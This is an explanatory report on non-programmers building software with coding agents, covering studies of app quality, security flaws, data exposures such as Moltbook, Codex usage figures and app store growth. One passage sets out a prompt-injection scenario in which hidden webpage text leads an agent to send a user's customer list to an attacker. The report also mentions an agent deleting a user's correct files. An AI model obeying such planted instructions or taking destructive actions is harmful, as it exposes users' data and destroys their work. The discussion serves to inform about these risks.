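In smaller studies, researchers can follow people from an idea to a finished program. *Can you feel the vibes?* (Gama, Calegario and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day event at a Brazilian public university, where 31 undergraduates worked in nine teams. Each team chose a problem and used AI tools such as Lovable and ChatGPT to build an app for it. The event lasted about nine hours, of which roughly five were for building.

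Of the 27 students who completed a survey, 19 called their app mostly or completely functional, six called it partly functional and two said it did not work. Only three thought their app had no bugs. One student said a single prompt had produced about 80 percent of the solution, and another said the result "sometimes worked, sometimes it did not."

The hackathon shows how quickly a team can make a prototype, but it is weak evidence of what untrained people can build alone. Only four of the 27 students came from outside computing, and they worked in teams with computing students. Teams with only computing students fixed some bugs by hand. The teams also chose their ideas on the day, so they could pick something feasible, whereas a shopkeeper usually starts with a particular problem.

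*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) describes how Cristina Mancas, a primary school teacher in Bucharest with no background in software, tried to build an app to manage class trips. She wrote most of a long specification in Romanian, with rules such as a class size of 10 to 27 pupils. Her co-author Christian Mancas, a database specialist at Ovidius University who had built her earlier apps, added four technical requirements. Google's tool built the app in about seven minutes, in excellent Romanian, and filled it with plausible schools and pupils.

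Testing the app took the pair more than 24 hours. Its calendar refused birth dates before 2013, but the app accepted them when typed in. The column headings in one table of trip totals had shifted and no longer matched the numbers below. Some pupils who had paid were listed as not having paid. The testers could book the same class on the same trip twice, and could change a trip's date to the year AD 1. Cristina Mancas had also asked for a Microsoft Access database, but got a web app that looked like one, which she couldn't download.

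She got most of what she wanted, but with faults that would have caused trouble in a real school. Mancas and Mancas concluded that almost anybody can vibe code. One case can't establish that, and she had unusual advantages. She was a skilled Access user, had just completed an online AI course, and knew the rules of school trips well enough that Anthropic's model would probably have rated her highly. She also had an expert to inspect the database. He built a comparison version in about four hours, a sixth of the time they spent testing Google's version. Most users would test less and find fewer of the faults.

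In a survey reported in *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), non-developers agreed more strongly than professionals that vibe coding let them build software they could not have built otherwise. But they also reported more breakdown or confusion when checking it.

### Which skills help

Knowledge of computing might help even someone who never reads the code. In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) tested this with 100 students in Zurich. The students took tests of computing and general reasoning and wrote a short essay. They also tried out sample apps, including a meal planner, and told an AI model how to copy or extend them. The platform hid all the code, so the students could judge the result only by using it. A grader who didn't know the students' other scores then marked each feature.

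The apps scored an average of 0.45 out of 1. The scores had a correlation of 0.39 with computing knowledge and 0.29 with writing skill, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People who reason well tend to do better at all of these tasks, so the researchers also controlled for reasoning ability. The correlation with computing knowledge then fell to 0.28. The correlation with writing skill fell to 0.19 and was no longer statistically significant.

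These effects are moderate. Computing and writing together accounted for about 21 percent of the variation in scores, so individuals can still do well without either. Prompt quality predicted scores better, with a correlation of 0.48. Students who used language models more frequently scored somewhat lower, so practice with AI didn't seem to help.

Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggested that computing courses might teach people to break a problem into parts and specify how each should behave. Their study can't confirm this, because it measured existing differences between participants and didn't include any teaching. Every participant had also taken an introductory computing course, so none were completely untrained.

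Computing knowledge seems to matter more here than in Anthropic's figures, where software workers had only a small advantage. The tasks may explain the difference. The students had to reproduce an app someone else had designed, so none of them could draw on years of experience with the problem, the way the accountant in Anthropic's example could.

People with programming training may do better partly because of what they put in their prompts. Geng, Mulla and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding*, watched nine students from an introductory programming course and ten from an advanced one build a web app on Replit. Both groups spent most of their time testing and debugging, and rarely looked at the code. But the advanced students' prompts were much more likely to mention the relevant feature and the relevant part of the program. An earlier study that Thorgeirsson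 and colleagues summarized found that the information in a beginner's prompt mattered more than its technical vocabulary. A non-programmer can therefore manage without jargon, but may not know which details the AI needs.

### Experiments with non-programmers

An experiment could separate the effect of the tool from the qualities of the people who choose to use it. BCG Henderson Institute's *Gen AI increases productivity and expands capabilities* (2024) reports the closest published one, which predates Claude Code. Consultants attempted a data task with or without generative AI. Those who had never written code reached 84 percent of a benchmark set by data scientists with AI and 29 percent without it. Many of those without it got little further than opening the files and cleaning the first messy fields. However, business consultants are used to working with data, and the researchers had chosen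 a task with a known standard for a good answer.

Someone working alone has to recognize a bad answer without such a standard. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) asked ten business professionals, mostly in marketing and sales, to find flaws in AI-generated analyses of a hypothetical television company's sales. They hid the code and explained each analysis in ordinary language. They also warned participants that the AI often made mistakes and offered a bonus to those who did best. Even so, participants found no flaw consistently, and each missed some serious ones.

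Noticing many of these mistakes required no technical knowledge. In one task, the AI was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000, and five of the ten people noticed. In a second survey, eight of nine noticed when the explanation had clear steps, but only four of nine did when each step also listed technical alternatives. Most people in the first survey overlooked that an analysis of sales peaks had ignored holidays, a basic consideration in marketing.

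This weakens the assumption that people who know their field will catch an AI's mistakes in it. But Virk and Liu used an older model, and their participants read about an invented company. The wallpaper seller can test her calculator against orders she has already filled, which is easier than finding a flaw in a description of a method.

Other recent experiments tested people who already had relevant training. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), computing students with an agent needed about six prompts for an initial programming task, while those with a chatbot needed 12. The agent hid differences in skill, but its users understood their code less well and found it harder to extend. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which 400 social scientists received two free months of Claude Code. Within six months they began 14 percent more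 empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers, though that may be too short a time to finish one.

A much larger experiment took place in August 2026 at an IT services company based in India. *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett et al., 2026) randomly assigned 6,806 employees to different levels of AI access. Of these, 2,556 were "non-coders" from departments such as sales and marketing, typically without formal coding skills. Each participant had two blocks of three and a half hours, with seven programming tasks per block. Hidden tests graded the code. The public registration contains no results.

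The researchers gave every non-coder either a weaker or a stronger set of AI models. They thought it unfair to ask non-coders to attempt the tasks without AI, and will assume that they would have scored zero. They can still compare non-coders with developers who had the same AI, and with AI models that attempted every task alone. If non-coders score no higher than the models do alone, they will have added little to the result. But the employer chose the tasks, so even a high score would not show how well non-coders do when they decide for themselves what the software should do.

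## Is the software secure, and can its makers look after it?

A program can do everything its maker wanted and still expose private data, or break a year later when nobody can repair it. An agent can also do damage while building the program, such as by deleting files. Careful checking gives some protection against both.

### Who checks the code

Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe questioned 162 vibe coders in February 2026 for *From Prompting to Verification*. The respondents were split evenly among professional developers, novices who had taken a course or built small projects, and "non-developers" with no formal training or professional experience. All three groups saw similar risks. They tended to agree that AI-generated code was useful for prototypes but often flawed, and that it could look correct but behave incorrectly.

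The groups differed more in what they did about these risks. About 45 percent of the professionals said they always checked the code before using it. Non-developers checked less often, and they were the only group with anyone who never checked. They were also more likely to give up on debugging code they couldn't understand.

The researchers called vibe coding "partially democratising" because it lets more people make software without giving them the expertise to evaluate it. The swimming club volunteer is an example. She can make a booking page, and she may know that AI code is often fragile, but she doesn't know to check what the server sends to each parent's browser.

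In all three groups, the typical participant said they checked AI code before running it and tested or reviewed it carefully. But these answers are self-reported, and someone who can't read code can only check it by trying it out.

When the researchers also accounted for how long people had used AI tools and how much code they wrote without them, it no longer mattered which group someone belonged to. People who did more coding without AI checked more often. People who had used AI tools for longer did not check more, though they were less likely to respond to an error by just prompting again. So practice with AI alone may not teach a beginner to check carefully. The survey provides little evidence about Claude Code, since only three of the 54 non-developers used Claude and most used ChatGPT.

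### Flaws that a scanner can find

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) measured security flaws in real projects. Its data are records of coding-agent sessions from open-source developers who had installed a logging tool called Entire. The dataset, first released in April 2026, covered almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects by September. About 69 percent of the sessions used Claude Code.

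The researchers ran a scanner called Semgrep on the code before and after each change to a project, then counted the new security warnings. They classed a change as vibe coding when an agent had written more than 99 percent of the code. Vibe-coded changes introduced 0.47 detected vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, about 3.8 times the rate of 0.12 for changes written entirely by people. The rate was 0.15 when people and agents shared the writing.

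These counts need some caution because the scanner looks for suspicious patterns and doesn't show that an attacker could exploit them. A third of the warnings were about automated build scripts that fetch another developer's component by a label, which that developer could later attach to different code. This is a real weakness in a published project, but a laundry sorter is unlikely to have such a script. Vibe-coded changes also removed existing flaws at twice the human rate, though they added about six times as many as they removed.

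The comparison may also make human code look safer than it is. The rate for all changes was only 0.13, so vibe-coded changes supplied a few percent of the lines counted, although vibe coding accounted for 41 percent of sessions. The other changes must have been much larger on average. If some of them added large blocks of existing or automatically generated code, their flaw rate would have been lower as a result.

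Everyone in the data was a developer and an early adopter of a new tool. A developer who leaves nearly all the writing to an agent works much like a non-programmer, but can still tell when to object. Developers in the study interrupted the agent or pushed back on about half of their prompts. A beginner would probably catch fewer problems, but would also tend to build smaller programs with fewer places for flaws. The sessions ran from January to September 2026, so they include the tools of the January surge and later ones. The researchers give one rate for the whole period, so it doesn't show whether newer models wrote safer code.

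### What experience adds

Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, recruited 159 developers through the freelance site Upwork and asked them all to write the same part of a website where users register, log in and keep a list of links. A third worked without AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini and a third used the paid version. The researchers told everyone to pay attention to security, then gave each working program one point for every weakness it avoided from a list of five common ones.

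Average scores were low in every group, at 1.8 out of 5 without AI, 2.1 with free Gemini and 2.3 with the paid version. About 95 percent of the programs were open to an attack in which another website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended. These results matter to the wallpaper seller, whose alternative to Claude Code might be a freelancer from a site like Upwork. A freelancer might take more care on a longer, better-paid job than on the study's $60 one, but hiring a person doesn't guarantee a secure program.

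More experienced programmers did somewhat better. The researchers reported that one standard deviation more experience, or about five years, raised the odds of a higher security score by a factor of 1.43. In their example, the chance of passing any one of the five checks rises from 30 to 38 percent. The paper's results table gives a smaller factor of 1.23, which would raise that chance to about 35 percent. Both effects are statistically significant but modest.

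The differences between the three groups were not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that Gemini could not fully replace experience. But the estimated benefit of the paid version narrowly missed significance and was larger than that of five years' experience. The experiment therefore neither confirmed nor ruled out that AI makes code safer. The clearest improvement was in password storage. About 40 percent of programs written without AI stored passwords insecurely, compared with 19 percent of those written with Gemini.

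Every participant in the experiment had at least a year's programming experience. They also took only a little over half of Gemini's suggestions, whereas a non-programmer with a coding agent accepts nearly all of its code. One developer, who already knew how programs should store passwords, noticed that Gemini's first version of the login page was written to save them as plain text. Another, in the same position as most non-programmers, trusted Gemini's code because he or she was "not knowledgeable enough about security implementations to know" whether it was insecure.

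### Code that gets harder to change

A program also has to stay manageable as its maker adds to it. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compared 518 open-source projects that had begun to accept code from agents, most of them in the spring and summer of 2025, with similar projects that had not. After a project adopted agents, the complexity of its code rose by about 39 percent relative to the comparison projects, and warnings from an automatic quality checker rose by about 18 percent. The complexity score measures how hard code is to follow, and it rises when, for example, one condition sits inside another.

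Agents brought lasting speed gains only to projects that showed no sign of earlier AI tools. Projects that already used AI code editors hardly sped up at all, but their complexity rose just as much. The researchers acknowledged that some projects differed from their comparison group before adopting agents, so agents may not have caused the whole increase. The data also end in November 2025, the month Claude Opus 4.5 came out.

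Complexity can hurt even a user who never reads the code, because the agent has to read it whenever the user asks for a change, and so does any programmer the user hires to fix the program. If the wallpaper seller adds a feature to her calculator every month for two years, a programmer may need many hours to understand it. Nobody has measured this for programs made by non-programmers, most of which are too new to study in this way.

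### Apps that exposed private data

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, became famous in early 2026. Its creator, named as Matt Schlicht in Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More*, said he "didn't write a single line of code" for it. He may be a programmer, and he said he had a vision for the site's technical architecture, but he made it the way a non-programmer would.

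*Hacking Moltbook* describes how researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, got into Moltbook's database on January 31 within minutes of browsing the site. Each visitor's browser uses a key to request records from the database, and anyone can find that key in the page's code. Supabase, the database service behind Moltbook, allows for this, and the key is safe to publish as long as the database has rules about which records each person may see. Moltbook's database had no such rules, so the key gave anyone access to everything.

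The researchers could read 35,000 email addresses, the agents' private messages and 1.5 million access codes that would have let them take over any agent's account. They could also rewrite any post. Someone using the site normally would have seen nothing wrong, and neither would the parents using the swimming club's page.

Schlicht's team closed the holes in just over three hours, but needed help from the security company Wiz. After the first repair, outsiders could still read other tables in the database, and after the second they could still change posts. The repairs took four rounds because the Wiz researchers kept testing and finding more holes. A volunteer with a booking page is unlikely to have a security company telling her what to fix.

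A much simpler mistake, leaving apps with sensitive data open to the public, affected more people. *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (Axios, May 2026) reported on an investigation by the Israeli security firm Red Access of apps and other material made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. Some of these tools made a new app public unless its maker changed a setting. Employees with no engineering or security training had used such tools to build software for work, often without telling their employers. Axios itself confirmed several exposures, including a Brazilian bank's internal financial information and a British cabinet supplier's conversations with customers. Red Access also described a hospital app containing summaries of doctors' conversations with patients.

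Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible items, but most were not leaks, since people often want a website to be public. According to The Hacker News' *What 2,000 Exposed Vibe-Coded Apps Reveal* (2026), about 5,000 looked corporate, and more than 2,000 of those, or roughly half a percent of all the items, held sensitive data. The companies behind the tools objected. Replit's chief executive said users could change an app's privacy setting with one click, and Base44 said the owners of two of the apps had made them public on purpose. Base44 and Lovable complained that Red Access had not given them the addresses they needed to investigate.

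Claude Code is initially safer in this respect, because it builds a program on the user's own computer, where nobody else can see it. Hindes's laundry sorter, for example, has no public web address through which it could leak data. The danger begins when a user asks the agent to put a program online, which is also when a personal tool starts to become a service for other people.

### Harm the agent can do while it works

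The agent may do damage while building a program, even if the program itself is flawless. One cause is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file so that an AI agent obeys them. Suppose the wallpaper seller asks Claude Code to look up roll sizes on her suppliers' websites. One page contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for AI agents to copy any customer list they find into a form on another site. She can't see it, but Claude Code adds the whole page to the text that the model reads next, along with her request. If the model mistakes the hidden text for part of its instructions, the attacker gets her customers' details, even though the calculator works perfectly.

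A flaw in one person's program can put other people's agents at risk, as happened with Moltbook. Thousands of agents were reading posts that anyone could rewrite, so an attacker could have planted instructions for them. Wiz warned of this but did not report that anyone had done it.

An agent can also do harm without an attacker, as when Kelsey Piper's agent deleted the correct recordings for her phonics game. Nolan reported in January that Anthropic had recently added protection against deletions after a user accidentally removed files. She listed this as one of several layers of security, along with Cowork's virtual machine. Willison noted that users don't have to configure the virtual machine. But the agent still has to work on the files in any folder the user shares, and these are often the ones the user cares about. Anthropic warned that making agents' actions safe was "still an active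 area of development."

Timothy B. Lee argues that Claude Code gains power by shifting risk to its users. He gives the example of Matt Yglesias, who downloaded the whole General Social Survey, a large set of data on American attitudes, into a folder. When Yglesias asked a question about the data, Claude wrote and ran the scripts needed to answer it. The tool can do this because it acts on the user's own computer with the user's permission, so the user can lose files if it runs a bad command.

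A programmer who accepts that bargain can usually judge what a command will do. Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, said in an interview on Willison's blog that she used to read every permission request "extremely carefully" and often refused. She now delegates much more because the models have improved. A beginner may never have been able to judge those requests, and can't count on the agent to raise doubts. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 percent of turns.

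Cowork and the newer safety checks in Claude Code reduce this risk by limiting what the agent can do. For a beginner, the limits are usually worth it, since few household projects need access to the whole computer.

### Asking the agent to find and fix flaws

Optimists can reply that a beginner doesn't need to check the code if the agent can do it. Guo, Patir and colleagues (2026), in *PRECEPT*, tested part of this idea with Claude Code, Qwen Code and OpenAI's Codex. They chose tasks for which the agents had written working but insecure code. When they showed an agent the security test its code had failed, it fixed the flaw without breaking the program 86 percent of the time.

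The agents did not carry the lesson over to new work. In a new session, on a task open to the same type of flaw, they repeated the mistake in 26.7 percent of attempts, compared with 27.5 percent for agents that had never seen the earlier failure. None of them had saved a note about the fix. When the researchers asked them to write one, they repeated the mistake much less often on variants of the same task, but showed no clear improvement on other tasks.

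General security advice made little difference. A one-line reminder lowered the rate to 25.3 percent and a list of 218 published principles lowered it to 24.2 percent, but both changes could have been due to chance. The rate fell clearly, to 16.7 percent, only when the researchers rewrote the relevant principle for the particular kind of code.

The swimming club volunteer could tell Claude Code to make her page secure, but a similar reminder barely helped the agents. They were good at repairing a flaw once someone showed them a test that exposed it. To write such a test, or to ask for the right one, she would need to suspect that the server might be sending out other families' records.

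However, the researchers built a system that does this work in advance. It runs an agent on practice tasks, finds where the agent's code fails the security tests, rewrites the principles to address those failures, and keeps a new version only if it helps in further runs. With the system, 97 to 98.5 percent of the agents' working code was secure on new types of task, compared with 80 to 82 percent without it.

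Those figures come from short Python exercises, each tested for one known type of flaw, so a whole website could still have other kinds. In the experiment on repeated mistakes, all three agents ran on Qwen3.6, a Chinese model, so Claude Code might do better with Anthropic's own models. But principles developed with one agent also helped other agents, so a company could build these principles into its product and protect users who don't know about them.

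Safer default settings would work in a similar way. Wiz suggested that AI tools could switch on the access rules whenever they set up a Supabase database, which would have prevented the Moltbook exposure. Dor Zvi, chief executive of Red Access, told Axios he didn't think it was feasible to teach the whole world about security. His mother makes apps with Lovable, and he doubted she would think about who should have access to what.

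## How many non-programmers took it up, and how much software followed?

The January articles don't show how many non-programmers had taken up Claude Code. The Journal's traffic figures showed that Claude's web audience had doubled in a year, but they covered Claude as a whole and may have left out people who ran Claude Code in the terminal. Anthropic spoke of record growth but released no data. Fortune (2026) wrote that Microsoft was reportedly encouraging even non-developers to use the tool, but gave no number. Anthropic later compared occupations within a sample of sessions, which can't show the total number of non-programmers either.

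OpenAI, whose coding agent Codex competes with Claude Code, released better figures in June 2026. They show that many people had begun using a coding agent for work other than software development. It is much harder to tell how many non-programmers were making software.

### Who was using Codex

On June 2, OpenAI's *The Next Era of Knowledge Work* (2026) reported that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users. About 20 percent, or roughly a million, were knowledge workers, including product managers, designers and academics. A little over 5 percent, or roughly 250,000, were personal users, who used Codex for help with activities such as hobbies, studying and household finances. Knowledge workers were taking up Codex more than three times as fast as developers, and personal users more than four times as fast.

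These groups are based on what people ask for, not on their job or training. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex by OpenAI staff and academics, explains that an AI classifier labels each request as software development, other work or personal use. Each user then gets whichever label was most common among their requests over the past 30 days.

If the wallpaper seller spent a month using Codex only to build her calculator, she would probably count as a developer, because nearly all her requests would be about writing and fixing code. A professional programmer who spent the same month having Codex draft memos would count as a knowledge worker. If the June 2 report used the same labels, its count of a million knowledge workers may leave out many of the people the January articles celebrated.

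The researchers checked the classifier on a small sample of employees. It labeled more than 90 percent of engineers as developers and more than 90 percent of sales staff as knowledge workers. The classifier did well on people doing their usual jobs, but the check didn't test how it labels an amateur who builds software.

### What "137 times" means

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, published on June 25, 2026, reported that the number of non-developers using Codex through individual accounts had grown 137-fold since August 2025. The number on business accounts had grown 189-fold. Among OpenAI's own staff, the increase was only 12-fold, probably because more of them were already using Codex at the start.

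A 137-fold increase is hard to interpret without the starting number, since it could mean growth from 100 people to 13,700 or from 10,000 to 1.37 million. OpenAI did not publish the starting number, but its other figures allow a rough guess. If a quarter of the 5 million weekly users in June were non-developers, there were about 1.25 million of them, and dividing by 137 gives about 9,000 the previous August. This only indicates the scale, because the multiples are based on people active within 28 days and the 5 million on people active within a week. The multiples also come from a 3 percent sample of users, so the starting group in that sample may have contained only a few hundred people.

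The starting number may also be too low. According to the note on their chart, the researchers labeled each person based on their requests in the 30 days before June 11, 2026. Someone who tried Codex in August 2025 and soon gave up would have had no recent requests to label. If the researchers left such people out, they counted only the early users who stayed, which would make the growth look faster than it was.

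Another figure from Johnston and colleagues better shows how far the practice had spread. Of the people with individual accounts who had used ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days, fewer than 1 percent had used Codex at all, and that includes developers. On business accounts, the share was 17.3 percent.

Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* that all of these figures come from OpenAI, which sells Codex. The paper's two lead academic contributors worked on it as paid contractors, and OpenAI staff reviewed it.

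Codex is also a different product from Claude Code and may attract different people. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* credited Claude Code and Cowork as the first such tools to attract non-coders in large numbers, but gave no figure. Huxiu's *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reported that Codex had about 600,000 weekly users at the start of the year, and that its first-quarter total was less than 25% of Claude Code's. That would give Claude Code more than two million weekly users around the time of the surge, but the figure doesn't separate programmers from non-programmers.

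### Office work and software

Knowledge workers mostly used Codex for ordinary office work. In a typical week, 72 percent of them used it to make documents, images, spreadsheets and similar files, and 46 percent used it for "code implementation." If about a million knowledge workers used Codex, about 460,000 of them had it write or change code each week, which is a large number even if only some were non-programmers.

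But code implementation covers everything from changing one line to building a complete application. OpenAI also counted data scientists' work as knowledge work, and many data scientists and academics write code already. So the number of untrained people who made a new program in a given week was probably well below 460,000. Data analysis grew fastest, more than doubling in a week, followed by research and document-making.

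OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) added that knowledge workers were increasingly building "lightweight tools that previously required engineering support." In one example, Taiyo Inoue, a mathematics professor, used Codex to write scripts that update his assignments and calendars in his university's course system, and estimated that they saved him four to five hours a week. In another, Luke Xing described his hearing loss to Codex in plain language and got a desktop app that tests his hearing and adjusts the sound from his headphones and speakers. OpenAI did not say whether either man could already program.

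The later figures are bigger but less useful. In mid-July, OpenAI announced 6, 7, 8 and then 9 million active users within a few days. iFeng's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) noted that this total combined Codex with ChatGPT Work, a new agent for office tasks, and that OpenAI had not defined "active." Dong explained in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* that OpenAI had just moved Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app. Some of the new users may have been ChatGPT customers who found it there. Claude's figures may become just as hard to interpret, because Anthropic began merging Cowork with its ordinary chatbot in September, according to the research firm Sacra.

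### More apps

Analysts can also count the software people publish. The number of new apps in Apple's App Store fell 48 percent between 2016 and 2024. It then rose 30 percent in 2025, to nearly 600,000, according to estimates by the research firm Sensor Tower reported in The Information. In the first quarter of 2026, it reached 235,800, up 84 percent from a year earlier.

Another firm, Appfigures, has a widely cited lower figure of 60 percent for the same quarter. According to Tech Edition's *App store growth surges as AI tools fuel new wave*, that figure covers Apple's store and Google Play together, and Appfigures found a rise of 80 percent for Apple's store alone, close to Sensor Tower's result. The 60 percent in The Decoder's *Vibe coding may be behind a 60 percent spike* is a different figure, which covers only Apple's store in December 2025.

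The firms also disagree about 2025. *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (Ariel, 2025) gave Appfigures' count as 557,000, up 24 percent, but it was published on December 5, before the year ended. All these numbers are estimates. MacStories' *App Store Chaos* notes that Sensor Tower has no direct access to Apple's sales data and extrapolates from its own incomplete data.

By July, a New York Times article had given a figure for the first half of 2026. The Star reprinted the article as *‘Vibecoded’ apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?* (2026).

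| Firm | Store | Period | Rise from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor Tower | Apple | 2025 | 30% |
| Appfigures | Apple | 2025, published December 5 | 24% |
| Sensor Tower | Apple | January to March 2026 | 84% |
| Appfigures | Apple | January to March 2026 | 80% |
| Appfigures | Apple and Google | January to March 2026 | 60% |
| Sensor Tower | Apple | January to June 2026 | About 100% |

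Sensor Tower's total for the first half of the year was about 560,000 apps. Subtracting the first quarter leaves about 324,000 for the second, slightly more than twice as many as a year before, so growth was still speeding up months after the January articles. But the rise had begun in 2025, well before those articles.

### More code

Programmers' own sites show a similar rise. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) studied new packages, which are ready-made code that programmers share for use in other programs. On the main site for the language Python, the number of new packages grew by an average of 1 percent a year between the release of ChatGPT and February 2025, when Claude Code first appeared, and by 23 percent a year afterward. On the main site for Rust, another language, growth rose from 19 to 123 percent.

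Some of these packages could be spam or abandoned experiments, so the researchers did a separate count of projects that had released a second version (within 90 days, for Python). Growth in these projects sped up too. On GitHub, the number of new public repositories, or project folders, rose 67 percent in a year. In September 2026, the researchers found 16.5 million public commits, or saved sets of changes, that credited an AI tool. That was about 20 times as many as a year earlier, and 87 percent of them credited Claude Code.

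Malo and colleagues were careful not to conclude that coding agents caused the growth. The date that best fits the change differs between package sites, and changes in the sites' policies could have contributed. Credit lines are also optional, so people may have begun leaving them in more often.

These counts are better evidence about programmers than about newcomers. Non-programmers have little reason to publish packages, which are useful only to people writing code. Some may appear in the GitHub figures without thinking of themselves as developers. Paterson, for example, needed a GitHub account to put his fasting timer online.

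### Whether anyone uses the new apps

According to Sensor Tower, App Store downloads rose only 3 percent in 2025, to 35.4 billion, and 2 percent in the first half of 2026, to 17.6 billion, while the number of new apps doubled. The download totals include every established app, so downloads could have shifted from old apps to new ones without changing the totals.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They found that successive generations of AI tools had raised developers' commits by a cumulative 180 percent, but finished releases had increased much less. They concluded that people were the bottleneck, because the later steps toward a release still need human work and extra AI work is a poor substitute for it. Across four app marketplaces, they found moderately more new apps but no increase in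 total use.

According to Huxiu's *AI正在制造App过剩时代* (2026), the economists ruled out the possibility that result hid a few big successes among many failures. A growing share of new apps had fewer than 10 ratings or 100 downloads in their first three months, and no new group of successful apps made up for them.

This is bad news for anyone who hopes to sell an app. It matters less for the optimists' argument about software that never had a budget, because those tools weren't meant to attract many users. Robin Sloan's messaging app, for example, has four users and would look like a failure by any of these measures.

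### What the counts miss

Most of the software in the January articles would not appear in the App Store figures, however many people made similar tools. Hindes's laundry sorter runs on his laptop, Stephenson's map of New York is a website, and Inoue's scripts run inside his university's course system.

Surveys can detect some of this private software. Malo and colleagues cited a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, with 1,719 responses from 97 countries. Thirty-two percent said their organization had skipped at least one software purchase because it could make what it needed in-house with coding agents. The survey did not check whether the in-house tools worked or lasted. Companies' own engineers may have built many of them, so the figure doesn't show how much software came from people without training.

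National statistics are even less useful, because the US government values the software that companies make for themselves by what those companies pay their developers. If an accountant builds a tool in an afternoon with Claude Code, it may add nothing to the total because she isn't paid as a developer. So the fall in such software from 14 percent of US software investment in 2022 to 13.3 percent in 2025 may not contradict the survey, though it appears to.

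None of the counts shows who made an app. TechSpot wrote that people with little or no coding experience were the main force behind the surge in the App Store. The Times article on the same figures contained no count of such people, and its main example was Marco Pérez, a software engineer in Chicago who had never made a mobile app before. With AI tools, he spent seven weeks on a news reader that earned about $500, then about one week on Stampa, which turns photos into digital postage stamps. Stampa had 20,000 downloads and earned about $3,000.

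*Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store*, published by MacStories, a site that receives many pitches from app makers, reports that experienced developers were releasing apps more often and that more people than ever were releasing their first one. The site had expected a wave of low-quality apps, but the quality of those it received had hardly changed. MacStories said it might be insulated from the worst apps, and people who pitch to journalists probably do take more trouble than most.

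The App Store's record year for new apps was 2016, with about 890,000 by Sensor Tower's count, long before anyone could make an app by describing it to an AI. At the pace of its first half, 2026 would pass that record, but professionals with faster tools could account for much of the rise. Publishing an iPhone app also remains hard for a beginner. Paterson gave up on making one because he didn't own a Mac.

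### Apple's response

Apple welcomed the new apps but blocked some of the tools for making them. According to the news aggregator Particle, Apple removed or blocked Replit, Vibecode and Anything, three apps that let people build software on a phone. The Information's *Apple Kicks Vibe Coding App Out of App Store, Escalating Crackdown* also reported one such removal. Apple relied on Guideline 2.5.2, which forbids apps from downloading or running new code that changes their features after Apple has reviewed them.

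The rule exists for security. Apple's reviewers check each program before the public can install it, but if that program can generate other programs and run them inside itself, users may run code that no reviewer has seen. Apple did not object to AI-written code in general, and it had added autonomous coding features to Xcode, its own software for making apps. A newcomer could still build an app on a computer and submit it for review, but the blocked apps offered a way to make software without a computer, so the rule probably affected beginners more than professionals.

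Developers complained that app reviews had slowed. In March, one wrote on Apple's forum that an app had been waiting for about a month. Particle's *AI-Built ‘Vibe’ Apps Drive App Store Surge, Slowing Some Reviews* mentioned a New York developer whose first app had waited about six weeks. OECD's *AI-Powered Vibe Coding Overwhelms Apple's App Store Review Process* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, described Apple's reviewers as overwhelmed.

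Apple disputed this, saying it reviewed 90 percent of submissions within 48 hours and took a day and a half on average. Its spokesman, Peter Ajemian, told the Times that the app delayed in March had needed an additional technical review, and that Apple approved it soon after the developer resubmitted it. Apple's figures and the complaints can both be accurate. The company was receiving about 200,000 submissions a week, so if 10 percent took longer than 48 hours, that was 20,000 submissions a week.

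The same figure suggests that new apps were a small part of the reviewers' work. At 200,000 submissions a week, Apple would receive about 2.6 million in a quarter, roughly 11 times Sensor Tower's count of new apps for the first quarter. Most of the rest were presumably updates, along with apps that Apple rejected or sent back. So an 84 percent rise in new apps does not mean the reviewers had 84 percent more work, although AI tools also help developers update their apps more often.

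Phillip Shoemaker, who ran the App Store from 2009 to 2016, told the Times that having many more apps "that somebody might use once" isn't necessarily a problem for Apple, because the store doesn't have limited shelf space. He was more concerned that there would be more junk and that someone with bad intentions could more easily get a harmful app past the reviewers.

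## What happened to programmers' jobs

In early 2026, people who agreed that coding agents worked drew opposite conclusions about how the agents would affect programmers' jobs. Pessimists expected agents to do most of the coding, and lower-paid staff who had never programmed to do some of the rest. Matt Shumer, in a viral essay that rattled financial markets, called AI "a general substitute for cognitive work." Optimists replied with the Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. They argued that if software got cheaper, people would want so much more of it that programmers would have more work.

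### When cheaper software means more work

Whether the optimists are right depends on how strongly demand responds to price, which economists call price elasticity. If the elasticity is e and the price of software falls by a factor of k, people want k^e times as much of it. If each program also takes 1/k as much labor, the total labor needed is multiplied by k^(e−1), so it rises if e is above 1 and falls if e is below 1.

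As an invented example, suppose 100 programmers write 100 programs a year, and AI cuts to a fifth both the price of each program and the labor needed to write it.

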